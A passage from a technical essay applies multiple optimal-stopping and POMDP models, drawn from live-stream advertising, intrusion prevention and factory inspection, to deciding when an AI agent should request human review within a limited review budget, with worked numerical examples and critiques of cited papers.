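For example, the policy in the two-date case with one review has one threshold for each date, and the best values are 0.436 and 0.20. Suppose the search starts at 0.60 and 0.40, the belief at the first date is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a and c are both 0.10. If the direction is (+1, −1), the two settings to simulate are (0.70, 0.30) and (0.50, 0.50). Over a very large number of simulated tasks, their average rewards are 3.357 and 3.419. Dividing the difference, −0.062, by 2c, or 0.20, gives an estimated slope of −0.31 for the first threshold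 and +0.31 for the second. Adding a times each slope to its threshold gives new thresholds of 0.569 and 0.431.

The second threshold has moved the wrong way, but the average reward still rises from 3.399 to 3.414, out of a possible 3.485. If the direction had been (+1, +1), both slopes would have been −1.11. Averaged over the possible directions, the slopes are −0.71 and −0.40, so repeated iterations tend to lower both thresholds, which is the right direction for both.

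Krishnamurthy and colleagues state that the algorithm converges with probability one to a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves. A much better setting may exist elsewhere, so Krishnamurthy advises trying several starting points. Convergence also depends on how quickly a and c shrink. If a shrinks in proportion to n^−κ and c in proportion to n^−v, where n is the iteration number, the usual proof requires κ − v to be more than 0.5. The three-state test used κ = 0.602 and v = 0.2, a difference of 0.402, so that proof does not cover it. The test also stopped after at most 1,000 iterations, whereas the guarantee applies only in the limit. The theory gives no bound on how much reward is lost by using a straight boundary when the true one is curved.

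### How well the tuned thresholds perform

On the first three-state example, with five stops, the tuned straight thresholds earned 12% less than the best policy computed on a grid. Krishnamurthy and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 simulated runs. They also tuned a softmax policy, a common choice in reinforcement learning, which stops with a probability that varies smoothly with the belief and need not be monotone or nested. The best policy outperformed the softmax policy by 40%, and the straight thresholds outperformed it by 30%. These figures are consistent if they are percentages of the best policy's reward, which would mean the softmax policy earned about 60% of that reward.

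The authors attribute this advantage to respecting the structure of the optimal policy. But the softmax formula, as printed, always gives a probability of one half for stopping when state 1 is certain, whatever its parameters. A policy that uses it can never learn to stop reliably at the best possible moment, which may explain some of the 30%.

For a more realistic test, they fitted the model to broadcasts on Periscope from the summer of 2015. They counted viewers' likes every two seconds and found that four levels of interest explained the counts best, with averages of 38, 21, 10 and 1 likes. The tuned policy for five advertisements earned 25% more than showing them at regular intervals, and 10% more than a policy that treated each advertisement as if it were the only one. The second comparison is more relevant to deferral because it measures the benefit of making the threshold depend on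 the number of stops left.

The data contained no clicks or revenue, so the researchers assumed rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four levels and measured gains in these assumed rewards. In the 2016 study, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found gains of 30% for a YouTube Live channel and close to 20% for one on Twitch, compared with regular intervals. Timing matters less when the hidden state changes little, and they suggest that the gain was smaller on Twitch because its viewers are more loyal and their numbers vary less.

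The largest test had 25 states, 25 possible observations and five stops. The comparison was with SARSOP, a general-purpose POMDP solver that also finds only approximate solutions:

| Policy | Reward relative to SARSOP | Computations |
|---|---|---|
| SARSOP | 1.00 | 18 trillion |
| Tuned straight thresholds | 0.91 | 125 billion |
| Repeated single stop | 0.79 | 125 billion |
| Regular intervals | 0.35 | 0 |

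The tuned policy consists of five boundaries, while SARSOP's has about 40,000 linear pieces. The computation counts differ by a factor of 144, although the paper's text gives a factor of 10. SARSOP's count is the number of processor cycles in its two-hour run, so it does not show how soon SARSOP reached a reward of 0.91.

This test problem also violates the theorem's condition on movement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built the 25-state chain by combining two copies of a five-state chain, and assumed the result would still be totally positive of order 2. A smaller example shows why it is not. If a two-state chain has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the first two rows of the combined chain are (0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.09, 0.81, 0.01, 0.09). For the second and third columns, the condition requires 0.09 × 0.01 to be at least 0.09 × 0.81, which is false. The tuned thresholds therefore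 did fairly well on a problem for which the theorem does not guarantee that thresholds are best.

### Thresholds for stopping a network intrusion

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) applies the multiple stopping model to computer security. The hidden state is whether an attacker is inside an organization's network. An intrusion begins with probability 0.01 at each step and continues until the defender has used all its stops. Every 30 seconds the defender sees the number of severe alerts, less serious warnings and login attempts. It has up to three stops, in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, block suspicious addresses, and cut off all outside access, which also shuts out legitimate users. The defender earns a reward for each step of normal service and for each stop made during an intrusion, and loses reward while an intrusion lasts.

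To learn how alerts depend on the hidden state, Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a 31-component network and attacked it. They recorded 21,000 steps, knowing at each one whether an attack was under way, and used the alert frequencies in a faster simulation. In that simulation, they tuned the thresholds over 10,000 training episodes with T-SPSA, their version of SPSA. T-SPSA replaces each sharp threshold with a steep curve, so that with a threshold of 0.5, a belief of 0.55 leads to a stop 98% of the time. Its step sizes shrink with exponents of 0.602 and 0.101, which just satisfy the condition for convergence.

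The learned policies performed almost as well as an ideal defender who knows exactly when the intrusion begins. They stopped nearly every attack and seldom acted before one had started, though they did slightly less well in the copied network than in the simulation. They did worst against the two stealthier attackers, whose alerts looked much like those from normal traffic. In the simulation, T-SPSA learned faster than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, though both came close to the best policy within an hour. T-SPSA also outperformed a classical change detector that uses a single threshold.

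The paper's proof that the stopping sets are nested has a gap. In the model, the reward for a stop depends on how many stops remain, but the proof treats a starting quantity as zero even though it includes this reward. The experiments do not depend on the proof, because T-SPSA adjusts each threshold freely.

Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their attackers followed fixed scripts and that their defender learned when to act but not which action to take. They planned to use game theory to study attackers who adapt, and to add a second policy to choose the action.

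### What tuning requires from an agent's deployers

To tune an agent's thresholds in the same way, its deployers need to estimate the total reward for any threshold setting. One option is to use a simulator with known P, B and r. For the billing agent, engineers could follow Hammar and Stadler and build a copy of the billing system, plant mistakes in the agent's work, and count how often the tests fail afterward. They could then estimate B, provided the planted mistakes resemble the agent's own. They would still need another way to estimate P, because planted mistakes do not show how often the agent goes off track by itself.

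The deployers could instead fit P and B to logs of the agent's past work, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did with likes. The fitted states would be whatever best explains the test results. A review may not help in a state with many failing tests, since the tests may be flaky. The logs also do not contain r, which the Periscope study had to assume. Whether the model is fitted or assumed, the thresholds are tuned to the beliefs that the simulator generates, which may differ from the deployed agent's beliefs.

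The other option is to try different thresholds on real tasks instead of in a simulator. SPSA needs only the two total rewards, but real rewards are very noisy. In the worked iteration, the two settings differed by 0.06 in average reward, while the reward from a single task has a standard deviation of about 4. Measuring that difference to within half its size would take about 35,000 tasks at each setting. SPSA can use rougher estimates because their errors average out over many iterations, but it would still need far more tasks than most deployers could spare for tuning.

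### Censored outcomes

A second problem would remain even with more tasks. The value of a review is the difference between what happens if the agent acts alone and what happens if a human reviews the decision, but only one of these can be observed for each decision. If the agent defers, for example, nobody learns whether it would have corrupted the customer records or found the mistake itself one test later. This is less of a problem for a broadcaster deciding whether to show an advertisement, because clicks measure what the advertisement earned, and not showing it earns nothing.

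A threshold rule makes the missing outcomes systematic, because the records never show the agent acting alone above the threshold or being reviewed below it. This can also distort estimates of P and B. In the two-date case, an agent with one review and a belief of 0.30 waits for the second date and asks only after a warning. Every review in its records therefore follows a warning, whether or not the reviewer found a problem. Estimating B from those reviews alone would suggest that warnings are equally common on track and off track, and so carry no information.

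Comparing whole tasks under different thresholds avoids having to see both outcomes of the same decision. It still requires knowing the full cost of each task, and an error that gets past the agent and its tests may be found months later or never. Hammar and Stadler note the same difficulty in their setting. They could calculate the exact reward during training but not in a live network, because the reward depends on the hidden state.

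Deployers can recover some of the missing information. The agent can record the action it intended before it defers, so that the reviewer can judge whether it was right. Deployers can also let the agent continue without review in a copy of the system and see what it does. For decisions below the threshold, they can review a random sample. If they review 5% of these decisions, each reviewed decision represents 20. But in a task with 200 such decisions, the roughly ten reviews needed may exceed the whole review budget. Sampling above the threshold would mean letting the agent act alone in a random sample of the cases where a mistake is most likely.

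## What human review must be like for the model to fit

Most parts of the multiple stopping model have an obvious counterpart in deferral:

| Part of the model | Live-stream advertising | Deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Viewers' interest | Whether the agent is on track |
| Signals | Likes | Test results and warnings |
| Stop | Showing an advertisement | Requesting a review |
| Reward for a stop | Advertising revenue | Benefit of the review minus the engineer's time |
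| L | Number of advertisements | Review budget |
| Discount factor ρ | The broadcaster's impatience | The loss from finding an error later |

The match is weaker when it comes to what a stop does. Krishnamurthy and colleagues build four premises about stops into the model:

- A stop does not change how the hidden state develops.
- A stop reveals nothing about the hidden state.
- The reward for a stop depends only on the hidden state at that moment.
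- Nothing that happens after the last stop counts.

Some advertisements fit these premises well. An overlay advertisement covers part of the screen while the stream continues, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider it safe to assume that it leaves viewers' interest unchanged. They call the same assumption a simplification for services such as Twitch, where the content pauses for the advertisement. Even an overlay does not quite meet the second premise, because the broadcaster could learn something about viewers' interest from the number of clicks, but the model updates the belief from likes alone.

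A general POMDP does not need the first two premises. As Krishnamurthy sets it out, each action u can have its own probabilities for how the state changes and for what the decision maker sees next:

new belief in state j ∝ B(j, y, u) × Σ_i π(i) P(i, j, u)

If reviews have their own P and B, the threshold theorem no longer applies, though a computer can still search for a good policy. The theorem's proof subtracts the value of stopping from the value of continuing, which is simple only because both choices lead to the same beliefs at the next step. If a review changes or reveals the state, the two choices lead to different beliefs.

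Policies with a simple form are common when the decision maker can see the state, but Monahan (1982) warned in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that imperfect observation "invariably" destroys that form. The theorem for multiple stopping shows that "invariably" was too strong, but it preserves the simple form by restricting what a stop can do.

### When a review puts the agent back on track

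An engineer who finds that the billing agent has misread the old rules will normally correct it, and the agent's later work will improve, which breaks the first premise. The two-date example shows how much difference the correction can make. As before, a review is worth 8 if the agent is off track and −2 if it is on track, the agent goes off track with probability 0.1 between the dates, ρ is 0.8, and b is the belief that the agent is off track.

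With two reviews left, the threshold at the first date was 0.20, because using one review did not affect the value of the other. Now suppose that a review puts the agent back on track. The probability that it is off track at the second date is then only 0.1, and the remaining review is worth 0.8 × (6.8 × 0.1 − 0.4) = 0.224. If the agent waits instead, its review at the second date is worth 0.224 + 4.896b, as before. It should therefore ask now if

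10b − 2 + 0.224 ≥ 0.224 + 4.896b,

which means b must be at least 2/5.104, or about 0.392. With one review left, the threshold stays at 0.436, because there is no later review to lose value.

Without repair, the threshold at the first of three dates was 0.370 with two reviews and 0.20 with three. With repair, it is 0.434 in both cases, so a larger budget no longer lowers it to 0.20.

However, these results depend on an odd feature of the model, which gives a reward of 10 for every error that a review finds. Repairing the agent early therefore removes a chance to earn 10 at the second date. The engineer's employer would more likely count the damage. Suppose that each date the agent spends off track does damage of 10, and that a review costs 2 and prevents the damage for that date. If the agent stays off track after the review, the thresholds are the same as in the original example, 0.20 and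 0.436. The two ways of counting differ only by the total damage that would occur without any reviews, which no policy can change.

With repair, the two ways of counting give very different answers. If the agent still has a review at the second date, its expected cost there is 3.2m + 0.4, where m is the probability that it is off track before it sees whether there is a warning. This consists of 2 for a review after a warning and the expected damage when no warning appears. A review now makes m equal to 0.1, for a discounted cost of 0.576, while waiting makes it 0.1 + 0.9b. With two reviews, the agent should ask now if

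2 + 0.576 ≤ 10b + 0.576 + 2.304b,

so the threshold is about 0.163. With one review, asking now leaves nothing for the second date, when the expected damage is 1, or 0.8 after discounting. The threshold is then 0.181.

So repair can raise the two-review threshold from 0.20 to 0.392 or lower it to 0.163, depending on when an error causes harm. In a third version, the error is harmless until the script runs at the second date, and redoing work built on it in the meantime has no cost. The agent should never ask at the first date, even if it is certain that it is off track, because a review just before the script runs has a lower discounted cost and also catches anything that goes wrong between the dates.

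The first premise is reasonable in some deferral problems. The hidden state may lie outside the agent, as viewers' interest does. For example, an agent that handles refund requests may face a wave of fraud, which does not end when an employee checks one request. A reviewer may also approve or block a single command without explaining why, which leaves the agent's misunderstanding in place. Even a correction changes little if the agent is almost as likely to be off track at the next step as it would have been without the correction.

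### The work that continues after the last review

In the model, the decision maker moves to a state with no rewards after the last stop and stays there. A broadcaster who has shown every advertisement has nothing left to earn from them. But the billing agent still has work to do after its last review, and nobody will check that work.

If the first premise holds and reviews do not change the agent's course, any damage they do not prevent is the same under every policy. The model can therefore leave out this damage, both before and after the last review, without changing the best policy.

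A model that counts damage only until the last review would give the agent a reason to use up its reviews just to stop the count. Krishnamurthy and colleagues allow a penalty for each step of waiting, and note that with such a penalty even an undiscounted problem ends in a finite time. This is a technical convenience for advertising but a problem for deferral. Suppose an agent has five reviews, each worth between −2 and 8, and every step before the last review carries a penalty of 1. The reviews can add at most 40 in total, and using them all immediately loses at most 10. The best policy therefore cannot wait more than 50 steps on average, however long the task is.

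The version of the two-date example that counts damage and includes repair has the same problem. If damage stops counting after the last review, the one-review threshold falls from 0.181 to 0.116. That is below the two-review threshold of 0.163, so the agent would become less selective as its reviews ran out. This accounting error reverses the nesting result. A model that treats reviews as repairs therefore has to count the damage from unreviewed work until the end of the task.

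### When a review answers a question

Reviews also provide information. Suppose the billing agent has written a command and assigns probability p to it damaging the customer records. Running the command is worth 2 if it is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, which averages to 2 − 12p. Declining to run it is worth 0. Asking an engineer reduces the payoff by 0.5 and reveals whether the command is harmful. The agent then runs the command only if it is harmless, so asking is worth 2(1 − p) − 0.5, or 1.5 − 2p, on average.

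Asking is better than acting when p is above 0.05 and better than declining when p is below 0.75, so the best policy is to act below 0.05, ask in between, and decline above 0.75. An agent that is almost sure the command is harmful has no reason to ask, because it would decline anyway. LookOut, Horvitz's email assistant, also had a middle band in which it asked the user.

If asking a question lowers the agent's payoff by k, the band runs from k/10 to 1 − k/2. It narrows as k grows and disappears when k reaches 1.67, which is the value of perfect information at p = 1/6, where an agent without an engineer would be indifferent between acting and declining.

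No reward that depends only on the hidden state can produce this band. A review loses 0.5 compared with acting when the agent is certain the command is harmless, and 0.5 compared with declining when it is certain the command is harmful. In the multiple stopping model, the expected reward for a stop is a straight line between its values at these two certainties, so if it is negative at both, it is negative everywhere and the agent would never ask. The value of a question comes from the choices it improves, so it depends on what the agent believes as well as on what is true.

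The upper edge disappears if the engineer can do more than answer. Suppose an engineer who finds the command harmful writes a correct one, which is also worth 2. Asking is then worth 1.5 whatever the value of p, and it is the best option whenever p is above 0.5/12, or about 0.042. The agent again needs only one threshold. This is the one-shot rule from the beginning, with a loss of 12 for an error and 0.5 for a review. That rule has no upper edge because it assumes that the reviewer always produces the right outcome. In general, the upper edge disappears when what the engineer can offer in the harmful case is worth at least as much as the loss from asking.

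Information also affects the later reviews. In the original two-date example, suppose a review reveals whether the agent is off track but does not correct it. With two reviews, the agent that asks at the first date knows whether to use the second. Its later review is then worth 0.224 + 6.176b instead of 0.224 + 4.896b, and the threshold at the first date falls from 0.20 to 0.177. The thresholds for that date are now:

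| Effect of a review | One review left | Two reviews left |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the state, no information | 0.436 | 0.20 |
| Reveals the state | 0.436 | 0.177 |
| Puts the agent back on track; each error found earns 10 | 0.436 | 0.392 |
| Puts the agent back on track; each date off track costs 10 | 0.181 | 0.163 |

The information makes much less difference here than the repair, partly because the agent has only one later decision to improve and the warnings already help with it. A review that both reveals and repairs has the same thresholds as one that only repairs, because either way the agent knows afterward that it is on track.

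The second premise is reasonable when the reviewer's answer comes too late for the agent to use. For example, a reviewer may correct refund decisions in a queue that the agent never sees again. An agent that gets the answer immediately and ignores it in later decisions would also satisfy the premise, but it would waste useful information from the review.

### Carrying on, inspecting and repairing

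Engineers who study factory inspection have worked with both effects since the 1950s. In *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration*, Ross (1968) considers a production process that starts out good, turns bad with a fixed probability each period, and then stays bad until someone repairs it. Each period the operator can produce an item without inspecting, produce an item and inspect, or repair the process, which takes the whole period. An inspection reveals the state of the process but does not change it. An item from the bad process costs C, an inspection costs I and a repair costs R, with C < I < R.

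For the billing agent, producing corresponds to carrying on with the work, inspecting to asking an engineer whether it is on track, and repairing to having the engineer fix it. Inspections in this model have a cost and no direct reward, so they are useful only because they improve later decisions. A model should treat a review that answers a question the same way.

Ross proves that the best policy needs at most three boundaries. As the probability that the process is bad rises from 0 to 1, the operator should produce, then inspect, then produce again, and finally repair. Some of these regions may be empty. The proof has two parts:

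- The total expected cost after choosing a repair is the same whatever the operator believes, because the process is good afterward. The cost under the best policy never falls as the belief in a bad process rises, and it can never exceed the cost of repairing. Once repair is best, it therefore remains best at every higher belief.
- The expected cost of inspecting is a straight line in the belief, because the inspection will reveal one of two known situations. The mixture argument used earlier for change detection then shows that the beliefs at which inspection is best form a single interval.

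Nothing in this argument rules out a second region for producing between inspection and repair. Ross gives an example in which it exists, with eight periods left, a 10% chance of turning bad each period, and costs of 4 for a bad item, 6 for an inspection and 10 for a repair:

| Probability that the process is bad | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.404 | Produce |
| 0.404 to 0.489 | Inspect |
| 0.489 to 0.521 | Produce |
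| Above 0.521 | Repair |

An operator who thinks the process is 45% likely to be bad should inspect it, but one who thinks it is 50% likely should not. At 50%, the operator will repair the process next period anyway, so paying to learn its state has little value. Repairing a period later also lowers the total cost from then on by 2.09, because fewer periods remain. This saving slightly exceeds the expected cost of one more item, which is 2.

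The second region for producing is easy to miss. Ross reports that Girshick and Rubin incorrectly stated in 1952 that three regions are enough in a similar model, and that Taylor published the first counterexample in 1965. In the abstract of the version published in 1971, Ross warns that the best policy need not have the three-region form "which intuition suggests".

The mistake may raise the expected cost very little. At a probability of 0.50, the total expected cost is 19.13 for producing, 19.18 for inspecting and 19.22 for repairing. An operator who never used the second region for producing in that period would add at most 0.07, or about 0.4%, to the expected cost. Monahan raised the general possibility that a simple policy may be good enough even if it is not quite the best.

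The inspection region in this example is just as fragile. It would disappear if an inspection in that period cost 0.2 more and nothing else changed. Ross's operator pays for each inspection but can have any number of them, while an agent with a review budget also gives up the chance to use a review later. Losing that chance has the same effect as a higher inspection cost, and even a small increase can make asking no better than carrying on or having the work repaired.

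Ross also gives a simple condition for when repairs are worthwhile at all. With a probability q of turning bad each period and a discount factor ρ, never repairing is the best policy if R is at least

C / (1 − ρ(1 − q)).

Without discounting, this is C/q, so a repair is worth more when the process stays good for longer. The billing agent has a 4% chance of going off track at each step. If each step off track wastes $10 of work, a repair in a very long task is worthwhile only if it costs less than $250. For an agent with a 50% chance per step, the limit is $20.

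The optimal policy can stay nearly as simple with more than two hidden states. In Rosenfield's *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information* (1976), the operator can again repair, inspect or do nothing. The paper assumes that the process can only get worse by itself, and that its transition matrix is totally positive of order 2, which the multiple stopping theorem also requires. Under these assumptions, the policy still has at most four regions. An agent might not meet the first assumption, since it sometimes notices and corrects its own mistakes without help.

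Inspections may also be unreliable, just as an engineer who reads an agent's work can miss errors. *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* extends several of Ross's results to a process that the operator sees imperfectly during both production and inspection. For two states, it gives conditions on observation quality under which the best policy has a particularly simple form.

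### Choosing the time of the next review

When reviews are the main source of information, a deferral rule can be a schedule of reviews. *An Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Policy of a Deteriorating System* (Mine and Kawai, 1982) studies a machine that passes through several stages of wear before it fails. The operator notices a failure at once but can learn the stage of wear only from an inspection. After each inspection, the operator either maintains the machine or chooses when to inspect it again.

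Mine and Kawai prove that maintenance is best from some stage of wear onward, and that before that stage, the worse the machine's condition, the sooner the next inspection should come. In one of their examples, an inspection takes 10 hours, maintenance 200 and repair after a failure 500. A machine found to be as good as new should be inspected again after 369 hours. A machine at the first stage of wear should be inspected again after 82 hours, and maintenance should start immediately at the second stage.

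A schedule like this is equivalent to a belief threshold. If failure is the only signal between inspections, the belief depends only on what the last inspection found and how much time has passed, so waiting for the belief to reach a boundary is the same as waiting a set amount of time. An engineer could schedule reviews of the billing agent's work the same way, asking to see it again sooner after finding a small misunderstanding than after finding none, even if the tests rarely detect that kind of mistake.

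### When some decisions matter more than others

The third premise also fails for a simpler reason than the value of information, which is that a review matters more for some actions than for others. The billing agent might be 30% likely to be off track both when it renames a variable and when it rewrites the customer records, but only rewriting the records is likely to justify an engineer's time. The model gives the same reward for a review in both cases because the hidden state is the same.

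In the original two-date example, suppose the agent has one review left and the second date is an ordinary one. If catching an error at the first date is worth 20 instead of 10, the agent should ask when 20b − 2 ≥ 0.224 + 4.896b, so the threshold falls from 0.436 to 0.147. If catching an error at the first date is worth only 5, the agent should keep its review even when it is certain that it is off track, because asking now is then worth 3 and asking at the second date is worth 6.4.

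An agent that can see the stakes can treat them as a second, visible part of the state and use a different threshold for each level. Nakai's later model, in which offers are visible, is closer to this situation than the advertising model. The stakes must still change in the same way whether or not the agent asks the engineer. This is plausible if the task determines which decisions come up, but less so if the engineer's answer changes the plan.

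The effort a review takes can also depend on the agent's history. An engineer has more to read after 40 unreviewed edits than after four. Adding the number of unreviewed edits to the state would satisfy the third premise but violate the first, because a review resets that number to zero.

### Handing over the whole task

Several of these difficulties arise because the agent carries on after a review, so they disappear if it hands over the whole task and never gets it back. The closest version of the model for language-model agents works this way. The hidden state is whether the agent's present attempt will succeed, which the model treats as a fixed fact that the agent learns about as it works. Whether "will succeed" is a proper hidden state is a question for later. Handing over ends the problem, so it does not matter what the handover would have revealed or how it would have changed the agent's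 later work.

Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 10, and handing over incurs a loss of 3 and always leads to a right answer. Let b now be the probability that the agent's own attempt will succeed. When the attempt is finished, the agent should hand over if b is below 0.7, as in the one-shot rule. One step earlier, it can hand over or continue. Continuing incurs a loss of k and produces a test result. The test passes 80% of the time if the attempt will succeed and 20% of the time if it will not.

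For most values of b, an agent that continues will give its own answer if the test passes and hand over if it fails. The chance of a wrong answer after a pass adds 2(1 − b) to the expected loss, and handing over after a failure adds 3(0.8 − 0.6b). The total is k + 4.4 − 3.8b. Handing over immediately has a loss of 3, so the agent should do that if b is below (1.4 + k)/3.8.

When the step's cost, k, is 0.1, the threshold starts at 0.395 and rises to 0.7 when the attempt is finished, because there is nothing more to learn. When k is 2, the threshold starts at 0.895 and falls to 0.7. If k is more than 3, the agent should hand over immediately, even if it is certain to succeed. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent should become more willing to hand over, or less willing, as it gets closer to finishing, because the direction depends on whether the next step costs more than its information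 is worth.

At every step, however, there is a single threshold, because the cost of handing over and the cost of continuing can cross only once. The cost of handing over is the same at every belief b. The cost of continuing never rises with b, because a higher belief makes favorable signals more likely and leaves the agent with a higher belief after any given signal. This argument works backward from the last step and needs no special condition on the signals. With only two hidden states, one can always order the signals by how strongly they favor success, which satisfies the multiple stopping theorem's condition on signals.

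The argument requires the cost of handing over to be the same whatever the agent believes. If whoever takes over tends to fail on the same tasks as the agent, handing over becomes less valuable just when the agent is most likely to fail. In the example, if they get half of those tasks wrong, handing over a finished attempt reduces the expected cost of errors by only 5(1 − b), and the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

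Many existing systems hand over to a stronger model instead of a person. In a model cascade, a cheap language model passes a query to an expensive one when its confidence is low. Bouchard observes in *Is Escalation Worth It?* that designers mostly choose the confidence threshold by trial and error, and analyzes how the choice affects cost and quality. A stronger model is easier to fit into the theory than an engineer because it is usually available immediately at a known price, and it can take over one query and still be available for the next. When an engineer takes over whole tasks, the review budget still applies, but it is shared among the engineer's tasks for the day instead of the steps of one task.

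*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that can pass a question from a smaller model to a larger one and then to a human expert. The system uses separate thresholds for the two kinds of handover and adjusts both using feedback from the humans. Adjusting the thresholds avoids having to specify the whole stopping model in advance, but the problem of censored outcomes remains.

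Coding agents usually have more options than finishing or handing over. *Bayesian control for coding agents* describes a controller that keeps a belief about whether a candidate program is correct. It chooses among gathering more evidence, refining the program, verifying it and stopping. These options resemble those of Ross's operator, since gathering evidence changes only the belief, while refining can change the program. In tests with six models and nine coding benchmarks, the controller helped most when verification was expensive and the cheaper checks were informative but imperfect. Engineers' reviews are expensive too, but the verifiers in this work are software tools, which can check the same program any number of times without fatigue.

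## When the reviewer errs, tires or is shared

The one-shot rule assumes that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. Engineers make mistakes too, and often on the same decisions as the agent, because what is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Suppose the billing agent faces three kinds of decision, and a review costs a tenth as much as an error:

| Decision | Agent is right | Engineer is right | Engineer's advantage | Advantage minus cost of review |
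|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Middling | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Hopeless | 10% | 15% | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Only the middling decisions are worth deferring. A decision might be hopeless because nobody still at the company knows what an old billing rule was for, so asking an engineer achieves little. The one-shot rule would set the threshold at 90% and defer the hopeless decisions as well. An agent that saved its last review for whatever it doubted most would do even worse, because it would always choose a hopeless decision over a middling one. If the agent can leave a hopeless step undone, that may be the best choice. When an undone step counts as half an error, the average loss is 0.50 for leaving it undone, 0.90 for acting and 0.95 for deferring.

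Let h be the probability that the engineer gets a decision right, and p the probability that the agent does. Deferring costs c_l + (1 − h) × c_w on average, which is less than the cost of acting when

h − p > c_l/c_w.

If h is 1, this is the one-shot rule. Otherwise, the decision depends on the engineer's advantage over the agent, which the agent can't determine from its doubt about itself alone. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick state in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) that when reviews are free, the best rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to train a classifier and a deferral rule together from samples of an expert's decisions. They point out that the expert may have information the classifier lacks, which makes it hard for the classifier to predict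 when the expert will do better.

A reviewer can be useful even if the agent is more accurate on average. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, and an algorithm's was 4%. The researchers estimated the doctors' error minus the algorithm's error for each photograph and gave the algorithm the cases where this difference was largest. The combined error rate was about 3.5%, partly because more doctors could look at each remaining photograph. The method needs a prediction of human error for every case. The algorithm's own uncertainty does not provide this, so the researchers had to train a separate model.

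Shared errors also undermine the threshold theorem. If the three kinds of decision are hidden states listed in order of difficulty, the rewards for a review are −0.08, 0.20 and −0.05. They rise and then fall, which violates the condition on rewards. Listing the middling state first and the hopeless state second satisfies that condition but violates the one on signals, because tests presumably fail most often in the hopeless state.

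The single threshold can then turn into a band, as it did for reviews that only answer a question. If the engineer's accuracy changes linearly between the three groups, the agent should defer when its own chance of being right is between 20% and 85%. Nesting still holds, because it does not depend on the conditions on rewards and signals.

### One person, several agents

The cost of a review also depends on who else is waiting for the reviewer. Wang and colleagues model an agent that can search old records for a missing piece of information or ask a person. They extend the model to several agents that share that person. In each period, an agent can search or do work that does not need the missing information, and it can also submit a question. The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. Until the answer comes, the agent can keep searching,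 and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds. Each unfinished task costs w per period, a search costs c, submitting a question costs κ because it interrupts the person, and an answer costs η.

An agent with no other work left has the two cutoffs described earlier. One is the number of failed searches after which it should ask, and the other is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits. If q is the chance that the next search succeeds, a waiting agent should search again when

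q × (η + w/a) > c,

because success saves the cost of the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. Suppose w and η are 1, c is 0.1, and the person is available half the time. With the search probabilities from the earlier example, q is 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop after five.

The agent should ask immediately if κ is 1.5 or less, after three failures if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. When κ is 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would afterward, because it can avoid the cost of interrupting only until it asks.

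Other work can make it better to ask sooner. Suppose now that κ is 1, the records contain the answer with probability 50%, and a single search settles whether they do. The expected total costs are:

| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent with other work should ask first, because searching would delay that work. The two agents are equally uncertain about the records, so no threshold on that belief alone can give both of them the right decision. If the agent asks first, the chance that the person will have to answer rises from 50% to 75%, so a policy that asks fewer questions is not always better. Asking first is better here only because the agent can keep searching afterward. If it could not, asking first would cost 4.00.

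When several agents have questions, someone must choose which one the person answers first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the person is always available and one search again settles whether the records have the answer. Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and the records have its answer with probability 75%. Task B costs 1 per period, with a probability of 10%. Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer it. The expected total costs are:

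| Waiting tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two tasks, the person should answer A, the urgent one, and let B wait. If C is added, the person should answer B before A. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C still needing an answer. If the person answers B first, there is a 75% chance that A will be resolved without help in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C. A score calculated for each task separately can't produce both orders, because adding C doesn't change the scores of A and B. Wang and colleagues conclude that no such score is always optimal, and the same is true of a rule in which each agent compares its belief with its own fixed threshold.

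They calculate the exact cost of each task alone and of each pair of tasks sharing the person. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's cost minus the sum of the two separate costs. When only the person can resolve the two tasks and there is no other work to do, this extra cost is the smaller of their two delay costs times the average wait, 1/a. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the extra cost is 2. The policy adds up these extra costs for all pairs when it compares possible actions.

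Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 simulated portfolios of three or four tasks:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| With prices for sharing | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from weighing searches against questions correctly for each task. Adding a penalty for using shared attention helps little on average when there are few tasks, but its benefit grows from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. The benefit also depends on knowing how often the person is available. When the policy underestimated this availability, a, by 0.2, it did slightly worse than the version without the penalty.

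In another test, language models carried out purchasing tasks while a script played the person. The prices saved 11.2% when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, though the saving varied widely across the ten portfolios. The script always answered correctly, as the theoretical model assumes a person does.

### Reviewers who tire

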